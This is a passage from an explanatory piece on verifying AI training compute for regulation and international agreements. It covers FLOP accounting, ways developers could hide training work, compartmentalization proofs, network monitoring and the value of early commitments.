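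At full 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared work used 40 per cent of that, an ordinary rate, the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold. Much of this remainder is unusable because the chips are waiting for data, but an auditor would need evidence of that.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar gap involving repeated work. A developer could claim to recompute intermediate results to save memory, but skip that work and use up to a quarter of the declared operations for something else.

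Auditors can sometimes avoid the accounting by proving that a group of chips could not have taken part in a large training run. This is the case if the group has only slow connections to the rest of the data centre, however efficiently it works. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes related tests, meant to confirm that a data centre is running finished models and not training a leading one.

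All of this applies only to chips the auditor knows about. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for existing chips that combines network monitoring with random checks of records the developer committed to in advance. In a discussion of that draft, posted as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the author agrees that secret data centres are outside its scope and calls them more a political problem than a technical one. This problem is easier for a regulator dealing with a company than for rival states, because purchase and rental records reveal many of a company's chips.

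Most of these methods also have to start before training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues for such early commitments because statistical tests on a finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in its training data. A developer that saved no snapshots and signed no records can still publish its logs later, but outsiders would have to trust that the logs are genuine and complete.
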